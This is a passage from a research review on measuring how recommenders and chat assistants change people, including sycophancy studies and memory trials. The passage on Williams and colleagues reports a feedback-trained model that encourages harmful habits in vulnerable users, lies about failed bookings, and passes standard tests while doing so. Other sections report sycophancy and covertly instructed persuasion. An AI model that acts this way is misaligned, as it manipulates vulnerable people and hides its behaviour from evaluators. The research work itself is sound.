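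The model calculates A_it entirely from what the person has watched before. A neural network takes the sequence of titles, weights each one, and combines them into an estimate of the person's current preferences. Two people with the same history therefore get the same estimate, and watching a sports film can raise a person's estimated taste for sport. Zielnicki and colleagues call the resulting term "intrinsic" preferences, which is misleading because earlier recommendations influenced the viewing history.

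An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose the average user has a 2% chance of watching a crime documentary tonight, and a recommendation raises this to 6%. A man who has watched many crime documentaries has a 10% chance without a recommendation. In the model, a given recommendation has the same boost for everyone, which here multiplies the odds by about 3.1 and brings his chance to about 26%. The gap between him with the recommendation and the average user without it is 24 percentage points:

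| Component | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection: he was already more likely to watch | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| Exposure: effect of the recommendation on an average user | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Targeting: extra effect of the recommendation on him | (26 − 10) − (6 − 2) | 12 |

Now suppose that he started out as an average user and that a year of recommendations gave him his taste for crime. The table would be the same. But without that year, his chance tonight would be 2%, or 6% with a recommendation, so the earlier change in taste accounts for all 20 points of selection and targeting. A recommender can target people well because it found their tastes or because it helped form them, and the decomposition can't distinguish the two.

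The estimates of 12% and 4% are limited in a similar way, because they apply to replacing the recommendations for people whose viewing histories formed under Netflix's existing system. Someone who had used a popularity-based service for years might have different tastes and miss personalisation less. Zielnicki and colleagues write that they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the influence of past choices from lasting differences between people, and they avoid precise claims about the value of personalisation to users.

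### A sleep campaign that retrained the recommender

Even if a difference between groups outlasts the treatment, people's tastes may not have changed. Suppose a woman has always enjoyed celebrity videos, but the system underestimates this and rarely shows her any, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. A temporary campaign puts one in her feed, she watches it to the end, and the system starts recommending similar videos. Months later she still watches more of them than a matching person in the control group because the system has new data about her, even though her taste hasn't changed.

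Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that this happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of users, until one had appeared in each user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, as did 2% of the second.

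The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The effect on total use stayed around 1% for six weeks, then became too small to detect.

Both groups were back on the platform's ordinary recommender during those weeks, but their feeds differed. For example, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the group that had received the boost (roughly 4.07% of videos instead of 3.92%), and books made up a 2.4% smaller share. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained the most.

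To separate the system from the person, Luo and colleagues write a category's viewing as

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

If the recommender has changed, the first factor should change. If people have come to like celebrity videos and similar material more, the second factor should rise most for those categories. Instead, it rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content, so Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform in general.

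The separation is imperfect because the first factor also responds to the person. Someone who develops a taste for games will watch more of them, and the system will then recommend more. Viewing hours could matter too, because the recommender uses the time of day, so people who stay up later may get a different mix even if the recommender has learned nothing new about them. The extra use was concentrated late at night, which could reflect a new habit of staying up as well as a better feed. It is also odd that games gained more than celebrity entertainment itself, whose share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign.

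Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in users, but their explanation is more plausible than a lasting change of taste caused directly by one video of under thirty seconds, in feeds of about 400 videos a day. Either way, the two groups' feeds still differed weeks after the boost ended, so their viewing in those weeks was not a same-options test.

The treatment group's reactions may also have altered the control group's feeds, because the platform trains parts of its model on everyone's behaviour. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. A trial that compares personalised with non-personalised feeds could have the same problem if, for example, its baseline is a list of popular items based partly on the personalised group's clicks.

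### Measuring again with identical options

A same-options test can distinguish between the two explanations if researchers fix a list of items before the trial and show it to both groups afterwards, in the same order. Nothing the system learned during the trial can then affect the list.

Suppose that after a trial, games make up 12% of the videos that the treated group watches on its ordinary feed, and 8% of those the control group watches. The identical list could produce any of these results:

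| Treated group's choices from the list | Control group's choices from the list | Where the difference lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% games | 9% games | In the recommender |
| 13% games | 9% games | In the people |
| 11% games | 9% games | Probably in both |

None of the three field studies included this step. Spotify could have shown both groups the same ten unfamiliar podcasts after the trial. Netflix could do something similar after giving some users popularity-based recommendations for several months. Twenty fixed videos a day would have taken up only about 5% of a typical feed on the Chinese platform.

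The list should contain items that neither group has seen, because someone halfway through a series may choose the next episode whether or not their wider tastes have changed. It should not show predicted or average ratings, which could anchor people's responses. Researchers should repeat the measurement some weeks later with new items, to distinguish a lasting taste from a passing mood. The platform has to keep people's responses to the list out of the recommender's training data, because the test could otherwise alter their feeds. If Luo and colleagues are right, a single boosted video changed what people saw for weeks.

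## Chat assistants compared with and without knowledge of the user

A streaming service can turn personalisation off by showing everyone the same popular titles, and a social network can do so by showing posts in the order they arrive. Both baselines are possible because the items exist before the system arranges them. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT composes its answers, so it has no stock of finished ones to sort by popularity or date. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that it generates each output anew for a single user, who gets one coherent answer where a search engine would offer several sources.

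The user's own words also personalise each answer. Suppose two tenants ask whether a landlord can keep their deposit. One asks in a single neutral sentence, and the other adds a page about how the landlord has cheated her for years. The assistant has no record of either tenant, but the second will probably get a more sympathetic answer. Researchers can't remove this kind of personalisation, because an assistant that ignored what people wrote would be useless.

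An assistant's answer is not neutral even when it knows nothing about the user, because training gives every model a default tone and slant. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chat assistants), Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked American students how closely explanations of government policies matched their own political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). When the models had no information about the students, GPT 4.1 Mini's explanations averaged 3.22 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 2.64. This gap of 0.58 is at least as large as the effects of personalisation the study measured on the same scale.

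### Candidate baselines for an assistant

One candidate baseline is the same model with its memory switched off, so that it can't use information stored from the user's earlier conversations. The model still receives the earlier turns of the current conversation with each new message, so someone who has chatted for an hour gets answers that depend on that hour. Researchers can remove this influence too by starting a fresh conversation for every question.

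| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, memory off | Background drift; the default tone and slant; the effect of what the user writes in the current conversation | The effect of stored information, and of any instruction to use it |
| Same model, fresh conversation for each question | Background drift; the default tone and slant; the effect of how the user words the question | The effect of everything the user said earlier, and of having a long conversation in the model's input at all |
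| Another model | Background drift; whatever the two assistants have in common | Every difference between the models, including skill, tone and slant, as well as personalisation |
| A fixed text on the same subject | Background drift; the effect of the information in the text | The effect of holding a conversation, the model's tone and slant, and every kind of personalisation |
| No assistant | Background drift | Every effect of the assistant, measured against whatever people do instead |

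As with feeds, a comparison with the memory-off version misses the effect of anything that both versions do, such as flattering everybody. A comparison with a fixed text would capture the effect of flattery, but a researcher who found a difference couldn't tell whether flattery, personalisation or simply having a conversation had caused it. A better trial would have three groups: one given the fixed text, one using the assistant with memory off and one using it with memory on. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of a conversation with this model, and the difference between the last two would measure what stored information adds.

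### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues studied how an assistant's answers change when it has information about the user. They recruited 38 students from 11 American colleges, who used the study's chatbot for about two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on ten days. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation.

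The researchers then put ten personal problems to five models. The problems came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten cases the forum had decided that they did. Each model answered under four conditions:

- with no context
- after unrelated conversations, which the researchers took from a public dataset and matched in length to each student's
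- after the student's own conversations
- with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student extracted from those conversations, plus an instruction to personalise the answer.

The outcome was a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than is warranted. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

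| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the student's memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

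Jain and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, so a memory profile raised Gemini's sycophancy rate from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT 4.1 Mini reached a higher rate, about 89%, but its change was much smaller because it was already sycophantic in 73% of cases with no context. Someone who looked only at the change would rank GPT 4.1 Mini as safer than Gemini.

The changes come from a regression that lets the effect of context vary with the student's gender and politics, so strictly they describe only students who were neither men nor liberal. The changes for other students were probably similar, since the researchers found no significant differences between groups, but a study of 38 students could easily miss a moderate difference.

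The unrelated conversations raised sycophancy too, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, although they contained nothing about the student. Some of what looks like personalisation is therefore an effect of giving the model a long text of any kind. If the unrelated conversations serve as the baseline, the student's own conversations add only 3 points for Gemini (12 − 9) and 10 for Llama, and for GPT 4.1 Mini the difference is −1. A baseline of fresh conversations would have attributed all 12 of Gemini's points to what the student had said. (Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish after many of the conversations and the researchers had to exclude those.)

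The memory profiles had no such control. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise matters more than the information about the user, and they found no sign that sycophancy depended on how well a model understood the student's personality. Researchers could test this by giving the model another student's profile with the same instruction. If Gemini's answers were just as agreeable, most of the 45 points would come from the instruction rather than from fitting the answer to the student. Either way, a user who turned memory on would get more agreeable answers.

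### Political explanations

The students also rated pairs of policy explanations on subjects such as immigration and taxes. In each pair, one explanation came from a model given the student's conversations and the other from the same model without them. On average, including the conversations made no significant difference to how closely an explanation matched the student's views.

Jain and colleagues had each model guess every student's politics from the conversations, and the students rated the guesses. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of them and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. Explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model's guess was more accurate, which the average doesn't show. Students whose politics the model described very accurately rated this match about 0.4 points higher for Claude, and about 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini, than students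 whose politics it couldn't infer.

Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that context often changes how well an answer reflects someone's perspective. This figure is hard to interpret because a model writes a somewhat different answer each time, even when its input is the same. The survey had no pairs in which both explanations came from the model without context. Such pairs would have measured this random variation, as matched control accounts do in audits of feeds. If students had rated 40% of those pairs differently, context would explain little of the 48%.

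The memory features of commercial assistants may also work differently from the profiles that Jain and colleagues used. They built these profiles with a simple method because companies don't offer memory features through the interface that researchers use to run models. The newest model in the study dates from November 2025.

### Memories that leave out the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) examines memory systems that developers can buy and add to an assistant. These systems extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the relevant ones later and insert them into the model's input. The researchers created a benchmark, MIST, to test whether these notes make models repeat users' mistakes.

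The benchmark starts from 598 questions with agreed answers, in science, medicine and everyday morality. For each one, a language model invents a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer, and two models then act out a conversation in which a user expresses it. The model under test later gets the original question. The sycophancy rate is

S = (correct answers that switch to the user's wrong answer) / (questions the model answers correctly without context)

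The results for GPT-5.2 depend heavily on how it receives the earlier conversation.

| What the model receives with the question | Science and medicine | Morality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.2 answers about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly on its own. With Mem0's notes, it switches to the user's answer on about 78 of them. The rates of about 1% in the first row presumably reflect chance variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's switching rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

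The whole conversation contains everything in the notes, so the extra sycophancy can't come from knowing more about the user. Bensal and colleagues trace much of it to the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers had the assistant challenge the misconception instead of supporting it, the later sycophancy rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. It fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake.

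When the simulated user held the right view, memory systems also corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong moral answers. Models evidently defer to the beliefs in the notes, which is a problem only when those beliefs are wrong.

These rates come from a test designed to bring the problem out. Each user has one misconception, and the later question is about exactly that, whereas most notes in a real person's memory would be irrelevant to a given question. The comparison between notes and full conversations is still useful for choosing a baseline. A trial that only switches memory on and off can't separate the effect of information about the user from the effect of summarising it badly. Adding a third group whose assistant receives full conversations could separate them. This matters because Bensal and colleagues greatly reduced sycophancy while keeping memory, by including the assistant's side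 in the extraction and summarising the whole history.

### Models that mislead only the vulnerable

Jain and colleagues and the MIST team tested finished models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how training can produce a model that treats some users much worse than others. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of many conversations, training made the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely.

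In one setting, simulated users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence to a chatbot that acts as a therapist. Most users rate good advice highly, but the researchers made a small minority "gameable", meaning that these users reward the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit. The chatbot received background information about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

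Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The same model also treated two users differently when their descriptions were almost identical except for their character traits. The result didn't depend on labelling anyone as gullible, because the model also learned to use other cues.

Williams and colleagues then ran the trained model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. With 2% gameable users, its scores were no different from those of the original model. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the trained model encourages a harmful habit in 90% of conversations with vulnerable users and 1% of conversations with everyone else, while a baseline model does so in 1% of all conversations. (These figures are invented.) In a random sample of users, the trained model's rate is

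0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.78%

| Who takes part in the test | Trained model | Baseline model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users without the relevant traits | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| A random sample of all users | 2.78% | 1% | 1.78 points |
| Vulnerable users only | 90% | 1% | 89 points |

Standard test questions correspond to the first row because they contain no background that would trigger the behaviour, so adding more of them doesn't help. A random sample of users could reveal the difference, but researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A sample of 38 people, the number of students in Jain's study, would have a 46% chance (0.98³⁸) of containing no vulnerable person.

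Changes in preferences would be even harder to detect. Suppose the assistant moves the 2% of users who are vulnerable by 20 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else, and that people's scores have a standard deviation of 20. The average shift is 0.4 points, or 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group, more than took part in the whole 2020 Facebook trial of chronological feeds. A trial that recruited only vulnerable people would need fewer than 20 per group, but researchers would have to guess in advance who is vulnerable, whereas the assistant learns this from users' ratings during training.

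Switching memory off might not provide a good baseline here either. A man who depends on the chatbot's approval may reveal this in how he writes, and a model trained on user ratings could detect it in his first message. It would then encourage him with or without memory, and the comparison would show no effect. A better baseline is the same model before that training, as long as the test includes people like him. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of users who appeared in training, but only the company that trained the model can do this.

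Common safeguards didn't solve the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful replies, yet it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot's bookings failed, the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and learned to talk people out of booking.

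All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say only that such feedback is plausible for certain minorities of real people. They also don't claim that the model changed anyone's preferences. They call its behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because it exploits the way users already give ratings and needn't change them in any deep or lasting way. For example, a gambler who likes encouragement may like it just as much afterwards. The experiment is therefore evidence about which users a comparison has to include, but not about whether real assistants shift those users' preferences.

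### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The company must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service and its algorithms, including risks to users' mental well-being and to elections. This gives OpenAI a reason to find out how ChatGPT affects people, though the duty doesn't require it to compare the assistant with a baseline.

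The designation also brings in Article 38, which requires an option without profiling for every recommender system. It isn't clear that ChatGPT contains a recommender system. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that the duty depends on when a chatbot counts as containing one, which still has to be clarified. An analysis in Tech Policy Press explains that when ChatGPT searches the web, an algorithm chooses which pages to fetch and cite. The user, however, sees a composed answer instead of a ranked list. The analysis argues that using persistent memory to shape answers should count as profiling.

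Commentators also disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that generates conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see no such division in the decision. They point out that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU are only some of its users there, and suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. In the full press release, which supports their more open reading, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says its new investigative powers extend, where applicable, to any related system.

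These questions determine what kind of baseline the law might provide. Suppose ChatGPT's memory records that a woman is a vegetarian who votes for a green party, and she asks about a new farm subsidy. OpenAI could offer any of three versions as its option without profiling:

| Version | What could still personalise her answer |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses web pages without using memory, but writes the answer with it | Her diet and politics, through the emphasis and tone of the answer |
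| Uses no memory at any stage | Anything she has said in the current conversation |
| Uses no memory and ignores earlier messages | The wording of her question |

The first version would be nearly useless as a control, because both groups would get answers written with their stored profiles. The second is the memory-off baseline. It could still involve something close to profiling, since the models in Jain's study could often infer students' politics from their conversations alone. The third removes the most information about the user, but an assistant that forgets each message after replying is a much worse product, and people would probably use it less. A trial could not then separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of using an assistant less.

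Data-protection guidance also complicates these trials. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data-protection authorities, advises online platforms to stop collecting data to profile users while the option without profiling is active. If OpenAI applied the same rule to ChatGPT, people who spent a trial with memory off would finish it with no new stored information. Turning memory on for everyone in a final test would then give the two groups different assistants, much as the short-video platform's users still had different feeds after the sleep campaign. The final test would have to use a memory-free assistant for both groups, or a fixed set of choices outside the assistant.

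The designation could still help outsiders examine commercial memory features, which they can't do now. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI for work on systemic risks. These researchers could ask for records of how answers differ with memory on and off, including for users who seem vulnerable. The right to request data doesn't let them randomly assign users to either version, so a trial on ChatGPT itself would still need OpenAI's cooperation or volunteers willing to change their own settings.

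## Trials that measure how chat assistants change people

An assistant may give more agreeable answers once it has information about a user, but this doesn't show that the user changes. To test whether users change, researchers have to let people use an assistant for days or weeks and ask them the same questions before and after. In two of the trials below, researchers switched memory on or off at random, and most of the changes they measured appeared whether it was on or off.

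### Liking an assistant and wanting more of it

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how an assistant that tries to build a relationship with its users affects them. To create versions of one model that differed mainly in this respect, they used a technique called steering. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, the steering vector, on examples of warm and formal replies. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers makes its replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it makes them colder and more businesslike.

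The team applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. At the warm end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. Steering is harder to undo than a written instruction to be friendly. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, it barely did so. Steering also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so some of the effects below may come from flattery rather than warmth.

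The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who were to talk to their assigned version of the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person a steering strength, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and an assistant with or without memory. A separate sample of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

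Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people can crave things they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the assistant was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of how sad people felt that the conversations were over. They also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

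People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. This liking faded, with the warm versions' lead on engagement falling from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week, a sign of wanting the assistant, was 6.0 points higher with warm versions and increased over the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

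The question about future companionship comes closest to measuring a preference shift, because people answered it before and after the four weeks. After adjusting for their first answers, people who used warm versions ended 5.8 points higher than those who used cold ones. Among people who had a single session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which chance could easily produce.

The 5.8-point difference is between warm and cold versions, so part of it could come from the cold versions putting people off AI companionship. A randomly assigned group with no assistant would have shown whether it did. The nearest substitute is the single-session sample, whose members were less interested in future companionship than people who had used an assistant for a month, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

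### Switching memory on and off

The assistant had memory for 999 people and started afresh in every conversation for the other 997. GPT-4o summarised each conversation in the memory group, and from the second day the steered model received these summaries with an instruction to use them. The group with memory gave an average rating of 83.6 when asked whether the assistant seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 in the group without it.

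| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Memory on compared with off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the assistant is | +7.4 | No significant effect |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 | No significant effect |
| How helpful it is | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Seeing it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
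| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Kirk and colleagues attribute the growth in attachment, and in the wish for future companionship, to warmth and to emotional conversations. They report that memory improved some markers of relational health but mostly had null effects. But the estimate for seeing the assistant as a friend has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the trial could have missed an effect of memory of a point or two on a similar measure.

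Memory may have added so little because warmth can make people feel known. Even without memory, warm assistants seemed 13.2 points more personalised to their users than cold ones.

Suppose a company offers only a warm assistant and tests it with memory on and off. If memory adds nothing to people's wish for AI companionship, both groups will end the trial with the same average. The company could truthfully report that personalisation had no effect, even though both groups might want about 6 points more AI companionship than if they had used a cold version. Warmth reaches every user, so its influence is a shared effect, and comparison with a memory-off baseline subtracts it. This case is realistic because Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a steering strength of about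 0.3, and attachment in their trial peaked at 0.5.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) built its trial around a memory-free baseline. The 992 participants talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant kept nothing between sessions. Another group's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

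In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant as the days passed and thought it more competent and useful. These increases were about equally fast with and without personalisation. By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with chatbots and to seek care or friendship from them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is the most likely explanation, but every group used an assistant, so the trial can't separate an effect of exposure common to all groups from background drift or the effect of answering the same questions every day.

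After five days of advice from an assistant, both the memory group and the control group were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, so comparing the two groups would also have missed this change. In the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a large file on the user seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

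Some outcomes did differ with memory. The rate at which people revealed personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. They also ended the trial less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the control group. Acceptance had risen slightly across the whole sample, so comparing only the two groups could wrongly suggest that using the assistant had made people warier.

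On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the assistant's advice than the control group was. Stored information can't explain this for the memory group, because the assistant had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues think the gap may come from the instructions on how to personalise replies, which the assistant already had. Jain and colleagues suspected the same of their memory profiles. A baseline without memory should therefore keep the rest of the instructions as similar as possible, or researchers may mistake effects of the wording for effects of memory.

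### Changes that need no stored information

Assistants with no memory of earlier conversations can also change people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The system reset the chat history after each conversation, so no reply could depend on an earlier conversation.

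People generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice rather than the assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people. The differences in preference and satisfaction are both about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to how people seem to compare other humans with the assistant. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the assistant, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points.

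In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of assistant, which were unlabelled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that trains its model on such choices would tend to make it more sycophantic for everyone, with memory on or off.

The subject of a conversation can matter as well. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would like to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

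| Daily topic | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Chose a human before | Chose a human after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points after personal conversations and fell by 1.2 after non-personal ones, a difference of 12.8 points. People answered the same question with the same options, so this is good evidence of a shift in stated preference. The share rose by 9.5 points in the open-ended group, which is the most like ordinary use. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record whom participants actually turned to. People may also have learned that ChatGPT was better at such conversations than they expected, which would mean that their beliefs about it changed more than what they want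 from a confidant.

Every group used ChatGPT, and the control condition differed in the topic people discussed. Comparing the groups can therefore reveal the effect of confiding in an assistant. A memory-off baseline would miss that effect if people confided equally with and without memory. The comparison can't show how much memory contributed, or any effect that daily use has regardless of topic.

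Before the conversations, the personal group was already 11.4 points more likely to choose AI than the non-personal group, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in groups of roughly 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and those who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to drop out if the study required it. Shi and colleagues still found a large effect after adjusting for people's first answers, but this adjustment can't remove every difference between the groups.

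Two shorter experiments in the same paper show how a control condition can have its own effect. People described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again.

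The paper's counts of people's first choices suggest a different reading:

| Partner in the chat | Preferred an AI before | Preferred an AI after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share preferring an AI barely moved among people who had talked to one. Most of the final gap arose because people who had talked to a human became more willing to talk to one again. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough, and a group that talked to nobody would have made the result clearer. But the gap seems to reflect the appeal of a sympathetic stranger at least as much as the appeal of AI.

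The control group's activity can also change the conclusion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days with a companion chatbot to 21 days of word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued their daily task after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game group. The chatbot was less habit-forming than the games, but the comparison doesn't show whether it made people want AI companionship more than they had before.

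### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Warmth and flattery are general habits of a model, but a company could also instruct its assistant to promote a particular view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on a chatbot platform they had built to resemble commercial ones. After 3,160 registered American voters had used the platform normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

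One group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. A control group used the same assistant without the instruction. The third group also used the unmodified assistant, but each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the trial.

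The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The covert arguments were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested questions that made it more likely to come up. But rarity explains only part of the result, because even among people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of that of an open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared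 with 212 in the open ones.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099. This estimate is less reliable because people's choice of topics determined whether they were in this group, but it suggests that some of the covert influence wore off quickly.

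An analysis that compared only average support for basic income could have missed most of the effect. The assistant moved supporters away from basic income by 0.022 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.057. If the two groups were equally large, these movements would partly cancel, and average support would rise by less than 0.02 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues avoided this by measuring how far each person moved towards the side the assistant had argued for.

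The baseline was the same assistant without the instruction, which is the right comparison for detecting a hidden instruction. Varying memory instead would be a poor test, because a company with a stake in a policy would probably give all its users the same arguments. Some participants in every group also brought over their preferences from another assistant they already used, so the comparison doesn't measure what that personalisation adds.

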